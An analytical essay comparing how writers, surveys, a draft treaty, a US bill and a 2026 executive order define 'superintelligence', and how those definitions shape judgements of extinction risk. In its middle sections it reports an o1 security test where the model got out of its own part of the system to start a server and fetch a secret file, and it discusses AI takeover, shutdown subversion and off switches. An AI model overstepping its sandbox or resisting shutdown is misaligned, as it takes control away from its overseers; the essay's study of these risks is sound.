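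Sosin's explanation is that people know a few scattered facts and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. In mathematics, programming and most administrative work, the gaps follow regular patterns and someone can check the results, so a machine that reasons well is "close to godlike". But he says most of what matters is the behaviour of complex systems, which even a perfect reasoner would have to observe. Sébastien's *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality* gives the title of Sosin's essay as *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That* and reports that Sosin still expects changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, but not overnight.

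If "superintelligence" means overwhelming superintelligence, Sosin is wrong that it has arrived, and the lack of disaster since then is no evidence about its risks. His argument about facts would still hold, because it applies to any machine, however capable. But the need for facts would limit some dangers more than others. An AI designing a new organism would have to wait for experiments, whereas breaking into computers mostly requires understanding programs, and Sosin thinks programming is one of the areas where reasoning alone goes furthest.

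Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if Sosin is right about intelligence, partly because it could learn tacit knowledge, the kind people gain from practice. For example, the German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No one at Zeiss knows the whole method, because hundreds of small tricks are spread among its employees. Smith suggests that a company could record everything its staff do and have an AI work out the tricks, which would require the ability to handle data rather than great cleverness.

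He has factories in mind, but the same method could help anyone with the right recordings make biological weapons. A government with an old weapons programme might have skilled staff to record, but a small group of terrorists would not, and would gain little unless somebody else's recordings leaked.

Pesce (2026), in *Relative Superintelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: "projected", which is an illusion in the user's mind; "relative", which surpasses people within a domain; and "actual", which surpasses them in all domains. He thinks the relative kind is here and creates a problem, because past some level no human can verify the machine's work. He overstates this when he equates superhuman with unverifiable. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, and anyone can see that a chess program has won. The problem is real where nobody has such a check, as with a long-term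 economic policy.

### Superintelligence as something nobody could control

Eliezer Yudkowsky means something far more powerful. He compares people to ants in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025) dates to 15 October 2025. The computer scientist Cal Newport plays extracts in his podcast episode *The Case Against Superintelligence*. When Klein asks why extinction is so likely, Yudkowsky calls it a "straight line extrapolation" from an AI that gets what it most wants, when that is not people living happily ever after. He says that people who put up a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap are trying to build a skyscraper, not to kill the ants.

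The comparison is mainly about motive, but Yudkowsky adds that people have become more dangerous to small creatures "just because we're doing larger things". Human brains have hardly changed in that time, so his example is about growth in power and in the size of projects. Narayanan and Kapoor could also use it to support their view that power matters more than intelligence.

The comparison with ants is also a better argument for a smaller disaster than for extinction. Builders have destroyed countless ant heaps, but ants are still everywhere. For an AI to wipe people out as a side effect, its projects would have to take over nearly the whole planet or something that everyone depends on, and people would have to fail to stop them. Newport imagines an AI that dams all the world's rivers to generate electricity. Unlike ants on a building site, people would notice what was being built.

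Yudkowsky doesn't think people are helpless yet. He told Klein that, with fifteen years to prepare, he would "build the off switch". He would put the specialised chips that AI needs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, so that humanity could back off if it was lucky enough to get a warning shot. This advice makes sense only if there is a period when AI is alarming but people can still shut it down. Smith might already call AI superintelligent during that period, but it would not follow that everyone dies.

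*Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a written version of Newport's reply, defines superintelligence as AI "so much smarter than humans that we cannot hope to contain or control them". By that definition, people could not control a superintelligence, so the only question left is whether anyone will build one. Newport finds it astonishing that Yudkowsky never explains how that would happen. He compares the interview to a bioethics talk about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, given by someone who hasn't shown that anybody can clone dinosaurs.

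A reader who works on AI safety, and who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, replied that Newport should say whether he thinks superintelligence is impossible or almost certainly more than twenty years away. If it might come within twenty years, the reader argues, people should prepare for it, as they do for retirement. The reader adds that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and some founders of the field feared it would kill everyone, talks about fences would be quite reasonable. This seems right, as the humor of the original comparison depends on nobody seriously trying to clone one.

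Newport's evidence about what AI could do is also out of date. In the autumn of 2025 he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything more advanced than basic demonstrations. The following February, Smith reported Spotify's co-chief executive as saying that the company's best developers no longer wrote code. Neither claim shows whether an AI could design a better AI unaided, but the weakness of coding models is no longer a good reason to think it couldn't.

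Newport also makes an argument that doesn't depend on dates. Yudkowsky described a security test in which o1, an OpenAI model, had to get a secret file from a server that somebody had failed to start. The model found a way out of its own part of the system, started the server, and commanded it to send the file. Newport objects that no "alien mind" was trying to escape. He says a language model predicts words and an ordinary program acts on them. Articles about this kind of fault recommend a similar workaround, so the model probably just repeated it. He compares such systems to a golden retriever with a weed trimmer strapped to its back, and prefers to call them unpredictable rather than uncontrollable.

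Newport may be right about how o1 found its answer, but o1 still started the server and got the file, and a copied method works as well as an original one. He accepts that this makes it risky to give such systems powerful tools. His argument would reassure people about more capable AI if predicting words could never lead to persistent pursuit of a goal, but his description of how a model chooses its next word doesn't establish that.

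In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) expects neither outcome. He wrote the essay in October, after OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts at once. He quotes Vinge's 1983 prediction of "intelligences greater than our own", then explains this as AI "exceeding human ability across all cognitive tasks", which is a much higher standard than Vinge's phrase. A few pages later, he describes it as a machine that surpasses the human mind in every respect.

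Klainerman doubts that any machine will reach that standard soon. Existing programs can improve parts of themselves, but only within aims and tests that people have set. He compares these programs to the cell components that chemists have made but that no one has yet assembled into a living cell. He also thinks AI is good at answering questions within a framework but has not demonstrated that it can create a new one. In this respect, he sees AI as more like Niels Henrik Abel than Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves the equation of the fifth degree. Galois later explained why, through the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his explanation transformed algebra.

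The extinction argument does not require an AI to be a Galois. An AI could break into a bank through a flaw in its software without having any general theory of such flaws. Nor does AI have to improve itself without help, since companies are already spending enormous sums to improve it. If "superintelligence" meant an AI that could win a conflict with people, Klainerman's argument would not settle whether one is coming. He does say that failures of control matter even without malicious intent, and that this danger requires no machine "with ambitions of its own". That warning holds under either definition, but his claim that fears of extinction are "widely exaggerated" needs more support than he gives it.

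| Writer | What "superintelligence" means | Conclusion about risk | After a change of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith in Asia Times | human-level reasoning with a computer's speed and memory | AI could take over if it also had autonomy with long-term memory, robots and automated AI production | If it means an AI more capable than all of humanity, it isn't here, and it might acquire the three things itself. |
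| Sosin | a better mind than your ten smartest friends | no sudden takeoff, because discovery has to wait for contact with reality | If it means an AI more capable than all of humanity, its arrival is still to come. The limit on discovery remains. |
| Yudkowsky | an AI able to get what it most wants, whatever people do | almost certain extinction | If Smith's meaning applies, extinction does not follow, because people may still be able to switch the AI off. |
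| Newport | AI too smart for anyone to contain | no need to worry until someone shows that it is close | If Smith's meaning applies, Newport has to argue that existing AI is harmless, not that superintelligence is far off. |
| Klainerman | AI better than people at all cognitive tasks | fears of extinction are exaggerated, but misuse and failures of control matter | If it means an AI able to win a conflict, only the second half follows. |

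### "It is here and little happened"

When Smith and Sosin say that superintelligence has arrived, they mean an AI that reasons about as well as a person and has a computer's speed and memory. They don't claim that an AI that could defeat everyone has arrived, which is what the people who predicted extinction mostly feared. Readers who miss this difference can easily conclude that those people overstated the danger, because superintelligence has arrived and little has happened. Neither Smith nor Sosin says outright that a quiet year refutes the extinction argument.

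Smith's own bet also implies a quiet year, since AI had not yet gained the three things he thinks it would need. And if Teslo is right about bottlenecks, a quiet economy is weak evidence of safety, because trials and approval delay a new drug but don't delay someone breaking into a hospital's computers.

A year without a transformation is stronger evidence against the narrower view, held by some people, that AI would improve itself explosively soon after matching human experts. How strong depends on how soon they expected the explosion. Suppose someone gives this view a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, the chance that the world is transformed within a year of AI matching the experts is 50%, and if it is wrong, the chance is 5%. After a year without a transformation, their confidence in the view should fall to about 34%. If the view gave only a 10% chance of transformation in the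 first year, their confidence should fall only to about 49%.

Even the bigger reduction assumes that the year was a fair test. The explosion Good described starts when machines design better machines without people. Smith wrote in February that AI was increasingly writing its own next version but that people were still involved. If so, the conditions for an explosion may not have been met yet. But someone who believes in the explosion can't give that explanation indefinitely, and should name in advance the point after which a year without one would count as evidence against it.

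### "It would have to be godlike"

Smith wrote in December 2025 about a "superintelligent godlike AI", and Newport complains about people convinced that "AI gods" are about to arrive. This language may lead readers to think that only a godlike AI could exterminate humanity, and that nobody needs to worry because engineers don't build gods. Newport makes the weaker claim that no one has shown how to build such a thing. Klainerman goes further than Newport when he turns Vinge's "greater than our own" into superiority in every respect.

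"Godlike" starts out as a figure of speech for an AI that people couldn't beat, but by the end of the inference it is a literal standard that no machine could meet. An AI could fall far short of that standard and still be one that people couldn't beat. According to Arbital, a superintelligence "is not omnipotent and can't obtain every describable outcome". Even an AI whose plans nobody could improve on might lose if the best available plan was a poor one.

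Klainerman's notes list three AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk, which provide a useful check on this inference. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving says about 50%, without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. All three estimates may be far too high, but proving that no machine will ever surpass people in every respect would not refute any of them, because they are estimates of extinction, not of whether such a machine will exist.

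Repairing the inference requires dropping the talk of gods and defending two claims separately. The first is that humanity is hard to defeat, so the danger threshold is well above anything that exists. The second is that developers are unlikely to reach that level soon. Klainerman's point about new frameworks could support the first claim. People fighting for their lives will do things no textbook describes, and an AI that can't go beyond what it has learned might lose to them. If so, an AI would have to be able to invent new ideas to reach the danger threshold. This is the most promising use of his point, though he doesn't make this argument himself. Anyone who makes it would still have to explain why an AI couldn't win before people had time to invent anything.

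### "It surpasses us, so we would be powerless"

People who are alarmed also change what they mean by "superintelligence". Smith's February essay begins with his pet rabbit, which had accidentally bitten his finger. If it had been a tiger, he reasons, he would be dead. He writes that humans are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet, or soon won't be, and that "for the rest of our lives, we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger". In the subtitle, he says that humanity's destiny is now "(mostly) out of our hands".

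The tiger is a strange image for this claim, because a tiger is stronger than any person, yet people control what happens to tigers by cooperating and using fences and guns. Smith's evidence is that AI does better than most individuals at winning mathematics medals, earning graduate-school grades and writing software. He then concludes that humanity as a whole has lost control, which changes the meaning of "us" from individual people to everyone together.

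The meaning of "surpass" also shifts, from being better at thinking to being more powerful. A world chess champion who starts without a queen will usually lose to a good master, despite being the better player. An AI that runs on its opponents' computers, in buildings where they control the electricity, also starts at a disadvantage. A large enough advantage in skill could make up for that, but "smarter than any of us" doesn't specify how large the advantage is.

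This objection applies less to Yudkowsky because of what he means by intelligence. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website for his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes intelligence as two skills, predicting the world and steering it. Two minds that are excellent at prediction will make similar forecasts of, say, the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky, but two that are excellent at steering can bring about very different outcomes because they may want different things. If an AI surpassed all of humanity at steering the world and wanted something that people didn't, people would by definition mostly not get their way.

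This makes the inference nearly valid, but test scores and conversations would no longer be enough to establish that AI surpasses people. Fable 5 may outshine ten clever friends for an hour without being any better than they are at achieving goals in the world. Somebody would have to measure what AI can achieve when people are trying to stop it.

One version of Smith's worry doesn't depend on a contest. He expects AI to act for longer and longer with fewer human decisions, while robots give it more direct control of the physical world. That could end in the gradual loss of control that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. The argument would then need a premise about what people choose to delegate, and they could still choose differently.

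### Which comes first, the definition or the judgement

A writer's definition of superintelligence could shape their judgement of the risk. Someone who learned the word from science fiction will imagine a godlike machine, and may find the idea terrifying or silly. The judgement could also come first, if someone who thinks the danger is remote picks a definition that no machine will meet.

Smith is the most useful case because he used several meanings within eight months. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, written in December, Smith (2025) imagines a "techno-god" that might kill everyone, but says he is not very afraid that it will. By February, he wrote that AI merely smarter than people had put human destiny mostly out of human hands. If his view of the risk depended simply on how he defined superintelligence, he should have been more afraid of the techno-god. Perhaps new models changed his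 mind between the two essays. He may also have been answering different questions, since someone can think a techno-god would probably spare us and still dislike being in its power. The essays don't show which explanation is correct.

Klainerman's definition and his judgement may both come from his wider views about reality and the mind. He believes that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind explores this larger reality. He includes intuition, moral sense and bodily experience in human intelligence, and to him these don't appear to reduce to calculation. Someone with these views will naturally adopt a demanding definition of superintelligence and doubt that machines will meet it, so his definition may indicate his doubts without causing them.

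Critics are often quick to explain other people's judgements in this way. Newport suggests that the rationalists, a community that he says includes Yudkowsky, had thought about dangerous AI for so long that after ChatGPT they went from asking what would happen "if" it came to what would happen "when" it came. Klainerman suspects that academics are alarmed partly because automation has reached their own jobs. Either of them may be right, but a belief can be true even if people have bad motives for holding it. One could as easily say that Klainerman, as a mathematician, has a motive to think that machines will never replace mathematicians.

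Some decisions don't depend on how superintelligence is defined. In *The Three AI Pills*, the blogger Zvi (2026) argues that anyone who expects only AGI has enough reason to support more safety testing, transparency, auditing and alignment research. In his view, full superintelligence matters for a further set of measures, which have real downsides. Smith, Sosin and Yudkowsky could therefore support the same safety tests without agreeing on whether superintelligence has arrived. They would probably disagree about international control of AI chips, which is very expensive and would be harder to justify if the only superintelligence is the kind Sosin already chats with.

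The writers chose their own definitions, so even a closer reading of the essays can't show whether definitions change people's judgements of the risk. To find out, someone would have to randomly assign people different definitions and then ask them all how likely extinction is.

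## How definitions change survey answers and official usage

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, who worked with the research group AI Impacts, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The survey varied its description of advanced AI, but only in questions about when it would arrive. Some of the researchers, chosen at random, forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labour, the point at which somebody could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The first group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the second group's gave a 50% chance by 2116.

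An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the forecasts put it 69 years later. One possible reason is that the people asked about full automation had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon's work may find it harder to believe that machines will do everything than someone who has only read the word "task".

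AI has improved so much since 2023 that the forecast dates are now outdated, but the gap between them is still good evidence that wording affects when people expect advanced AI. It doesn't show how dangerous they think such AI would be, because a researcher could move her date by seventy years without changing her estimate of the chance that such AI, once built, would kill everyone.

Metaculus asks forecasters about two kinds of AGI, and they expect the second some years after the first. The first requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn an old video game, among other things. The second also requires it to assemble a complicated model car. A forecaster who expected robots to lag could therefore give widely separated dates even if she thought AI would soon outthink every scientist. The gap would mostly reflect her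 doubts about robots, which matter to the extinction argument only if an AI would need machines of its own to do without people.

Grace and colleagues also varied the wording of a question about extinction. When they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When they asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, the median was 10%. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable. Mentioning the loss of control seems to have raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine. But both versions left the AI's level of ability vague, so the results don't show how a different definition of superintelligence would change the answers.

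Another question in that survey did specify a level of ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Because the question named only one level, we can't tell from the answers whether a higher or lower one would have worried people more.

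Changing only the name of a technology can affect how people judge it. Langer and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, by giving different names to decision-making software (*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, 2022). The names affected how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it. The experiments concerned ordinary software, so they are only indirect evidence about the word "superintelligence".

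A direct test would have to vary the word and the definition separately, because changing both at once would mix their effects. Half the participants could read about "AI" and half about "superintelligence". Within each half, some could be told that the system outperforms a typical adult and others that it outperforms all of humanity working together. If only the word mattered, people would be more worried by a "superintelligence" that outperforms a typical adult than by an "AI" that outperforms humanity.

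### The Statement on Superintelligence

People who draft petitions, treaties and laws have to choose a definition without waiting for such a test. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It doesn't specify which tools the humans may use.

This threshold appears in an introductory sentence about what many leading AI companies are trying to build. The demand that follows uses the word "superintelligence" alone, so people can quote it without the threshold. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres, quotes only the call for a prohibition. A reader who takes "superintelligence" in Smith's sense, as human-level reasoning with a computer's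 speed and memory, could conclude that the signatories want to prohibit something that already exists.

The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop "superhuman AI" until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The statement used the term "superintelligence" instead, and the same people might have answered differently if the poll had used it too.

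### A treaty that relies on computing power

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe their draft agreement as one way to carry out the prohibition that the statement demands. They define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". This is nearly the same as the statement's threshold, but it says "all" instead of "essentially all". Read literally, the definition would exclude every possible machine, because the tasks would include tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly. A company could also build an AI that outperformed people at everything except crossword puzzles and claim that it was not a superintelligence.

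The agreement mostly avoids this problem because its main limits don't use the definition. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require an international coalition to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how long they have been running without deciding how intelligent the resulting model is. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a new run of that size would be prohibited, although Scher and colleagues don't claim that the model is a superintelligence.

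They set the limit so low partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. They also want to stop development before it reaches AGI that could automate AI research and so might quickly produce a superintelligence. The rule therefore takes effect well before an AI meets their definition of superintelligence, the outcome they fear most.

A limit on computing power is an absolute threshold, but the ability it permits rises as training methods improve. Suppose each year developers need only a third as much computing to produce the same ability. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations does today. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit to become more capable, perhaps much more, and therefore propose restricting research on better methods too. The definition of superintelligence matters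 again for these restrictions, because somebody has to decide which research "advances toward artificial superintelligence".

### A bill with two definitions in one

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban. A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts an AI as artificial superintelligence if it meets either of two conditions:

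- Its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or somebody could easily modify it so that they did.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first condition compares AI with people and doesn't mention danger. An AI could meet it by matching people without exceeding them. "A broad range" is also far less than "essentially all", and the summary doesn't specify which people the AI has to match. Most writers would call a machine at this threshold AGI, though some might call it an ordinary chatbot.

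The second condition is a danger threshold, much like "takeover-capable AI", a term one of Raemon's readers proposed. It would cover an AI that was poor at most mental work but could win a conflict with humanity. Both conditions are useful for preventing extinction, since the first is easier to test and the second describes what people fear. An inspector could test the first by comparing an AI with people on a set of tasks, but to apply the second she would have to estimate how governments and armies would respond to a hypothetical attack.

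Accounts of the bill differ on the first condition. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the proposed ban covers AI that "surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields", or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence". An AI that only matched human ability would therefore be illegal under the summary but legal under the other two descriptions.

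The statement from Sanders's office also includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". A rather limited program might be able to do that. In the summary, such abilities don't make an AI a superintelligence, and a new federal agency would supervise their removal.

The comparison group could matter more than the verb. Suppose a chatbot outperforms a typical adult in 60 of 100 fields and the best expert in 5. If "human" means a typical adult, the chatbot surpasses people in most fields and the law prohibits it. If it means the best expert, the chatbot falls far short of that threshold. An engineer needs to know in advance which comparison a court would make, because recklessly violating certain provisions could bring up to twenty years in prison.

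Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 23 September 2026 and Casar the House bill the next day. The Standard reports that the ban would also restrict systems that could help create a superintelligence. These would include some of the potential builders of superintelligence that one of Raemon's critics wanted to distinguish from an AI already beyond control. The House bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new department had set safety rules. For the pause, the bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the department's head would adjust every year. That is ten times the limit in the treaty, so the pause would not apply to a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1. The ban might still apply if the model met one of the definitions of superintelligence. Neither bill has become law.

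### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

Six days after Sanders introduced his bill, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave the term a much broader meaning. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It doesn't apply to statutes, and agencies don't have to alter contracts, regulations or other documents already issued. Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the older terms in any applicable setting.

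Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the order, which for now defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls "artificial intelligence". The U.S. Code defines that as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. This definition has no comparison group or margin, and a system can meet it by doing one thing. Programs that recommend films or predict which bank transactions are fraudulent meet it, and so would Deep Blue, which Bostrom's definition excludes.

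Trump's stated reason for the new name is that "artificial" undersells the technology. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he told the United Nations the word makes it "sound fake". A White House fact sheet says the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of today's systems. Hindustan Times reports that the change is also meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

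If that is a motive, the administration hopes a new name will make people less worried. This could backfire, because many people know the word "superintelligence" mainly from warnings about extinction. Polls taken before and after the order won't show what effect the name had, because the many news reports about AI accidents and pauses in training in the autumn of 2026 could also have changed people's opinions.

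The order gives Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him proposed legislation with a new definition to replace the interim one. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter notes that the order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal and that only Congress can change the statutory definition. No new definition seems to have become public by the end of November. The interim definition applies until a later presidential action or an Act of Congress replaces it.

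The new definition must reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section, but that section is only a loose guide. In it, Trump writes that today's most advanced systems "amplify human ingenuity" and let Americans achieve "what was previously impossible". This compares people who have AI with people who don't, much as Anthropic's CB-1 threshold does for weapons, and doesn't require the AI to outperform anyone. A telescope also lets astronomers do what was previously impossible, so the new definition will need more criteria to distinguish one kind of machine from another.

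Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* predicts that the proposal will build on a speech by the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about economic growth, scientific discovery, national competitiveness and the testing of models. None of these policy aims defines how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent.

If Congress replaced the existing definition of AI with one that covered only the most advanced systems, laws that now apply to simpler programs might stop applying to them. A broader definition would extend those laws to products they don't yet cover. Arnold & Porter therefore advises companies to watch the process, although the order itself changes no statute and places no duties on private companies.

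Trump's remarks go further than his order. According to Arnold & Porter, he posted on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that he wrote in late November that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. He didn't explain who would have to use it.

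### Companies that adopted the term

Some companies changed their language without being legally required to. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* summarises a CNBC report on the earnings calls for the third quarter of 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX said "super intelligence" where they would previously have said "AI". The chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet continued to say "AI".

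24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) relays a Yahoo Finance post saying that all three companies had switched to "SI" in their earnings releases. Microsoft's chief executive could have said "AI" on the call while the company's release used "SI", so the two reports don't necessarily conflict. The article calls the change coordinated, but its only evidence is that the three releases came out in the same week. Each company could have been responding separately to the same order.

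Zuckerberg's use of the term is also weak evidence of the order's influence, since Meta had already named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In October 2026 he said that Muse, Meta's AI assistant, was how the company would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. He may have meant that a later version would be superintelligent, but people can already use Muse, so a customer could easily think he was describing the present version.

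Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips* reports that SpaceX's "Super Intelligence (SI)" segment had $7.6 billion in revenue for the quarter. The segment runs the chatbot Grok and rents out computing capacity. Growth in its revenue therefore doesn't show that anyone has built a machine more capable than people, because SpaceX may just have rented out more computers.

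IBM has used both meanings. Its earnings release used "SI" for technology that companies already sell, but Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that IBM describes artificial superintelligence as a "hypothetical" system with intellectual abilities beyond those of humans.

Raemon had predicted that people would stretch the word, but only to machines that were at least fairly general and superhuman in some respects. The federal definition also includes software that is neither.

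### What a rule about superintelligence would cover

Suppose Congress passed a law that said only, "No federal agency may use superintelligence unless a person approves each of its decisions." The government already runs America.gov, a website where Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok answer plain-language questions about public services. MeriTalk reports that the White House used the term "super intelligence" in describing the site. If the law adopted the meaning in Trump's order, an official would have to approve every answer about passport renewal and every decision by a spam filter. If it adopted Scher and colleagues' meaning, it would cover no existing system, and agencies could let present AI make any decision without approval.

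The table compares the definitions. The last column applies to a hypothetical chatbot that is better than a typical adult in most fields but worse than the best experts in nearly all of them.

| Source of the definition | Comparison group | Margin | Breadth | Does it cover the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | all humans | "significantly" | essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
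| Scher and colleagues | humans | "substantially" | all cognitive tasks | No |
| Sanders and Casar, first condition | humans, unspecified | none, since matching is enough | a broad range of domains or tasks | Yes, if the comparison is with a typical adult |
| Trump's order, interim definition | none | none | any single use | Yes |

Spelling is a poor guide to what the term means. Trump's order uses "super intelligence" and the proposed ban uses "artificial superintelligence", so a lawyer could argue that they are different terms. But "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same in a speech, and companies have used both for the same products.

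If the ban became law, Trump's order would not extend it to ordinary AI such as spam filters, because the ban would have its own definition of superintelligence and the order does not apply where the law provides otherwise. The terminology would still be awkward. Officials would run a "Super Intelligence" website while enforcing a ban on artificial superintelligence, and The Standard reports that the bills would assign enforcement to a Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose name uses a term that the executive branch has promised not to acknowledge.

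The confusion is harder to avoid in documents that have no legal definition. Tom's Guide imagines a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" and asks whether it would be about ChatGPT, AI agents that act for their users, or a hypothetical system more intelligent than any human. Statistics could also mislead. If an agency reported that its "super intelligence" had run for a year without a serious accident, a reader might be reassured about machines that could defeat humanity, even though the record mostly covered chatbots and fraud detection. Reports that use the term would need to name the systems it covers.

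Rules can avoid the problem by not depending on the word. On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six technology companies. Despite the accord's title, its controls and audits are meant for every company "training and deploying frontier models" (the most advanced ones). The House bill's pause depends on computing operations, and OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do to a defended computer system. These terms also have uncertain boundaries, but renaming AI doesn't change what they cover.

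Pollsters can't easily avoid the word when asking people about superintelligence. Suppose 60% of people supported a ban on it in 2025 and 40% did in 2027. Support might have fallen because people became less afraid of machines more capable than humanity, or because they learned to use the word for the assistant on their phones. To tell which, a pollster would have to define the term in both years, or ask opponents of a ban what they think it would prohibit.
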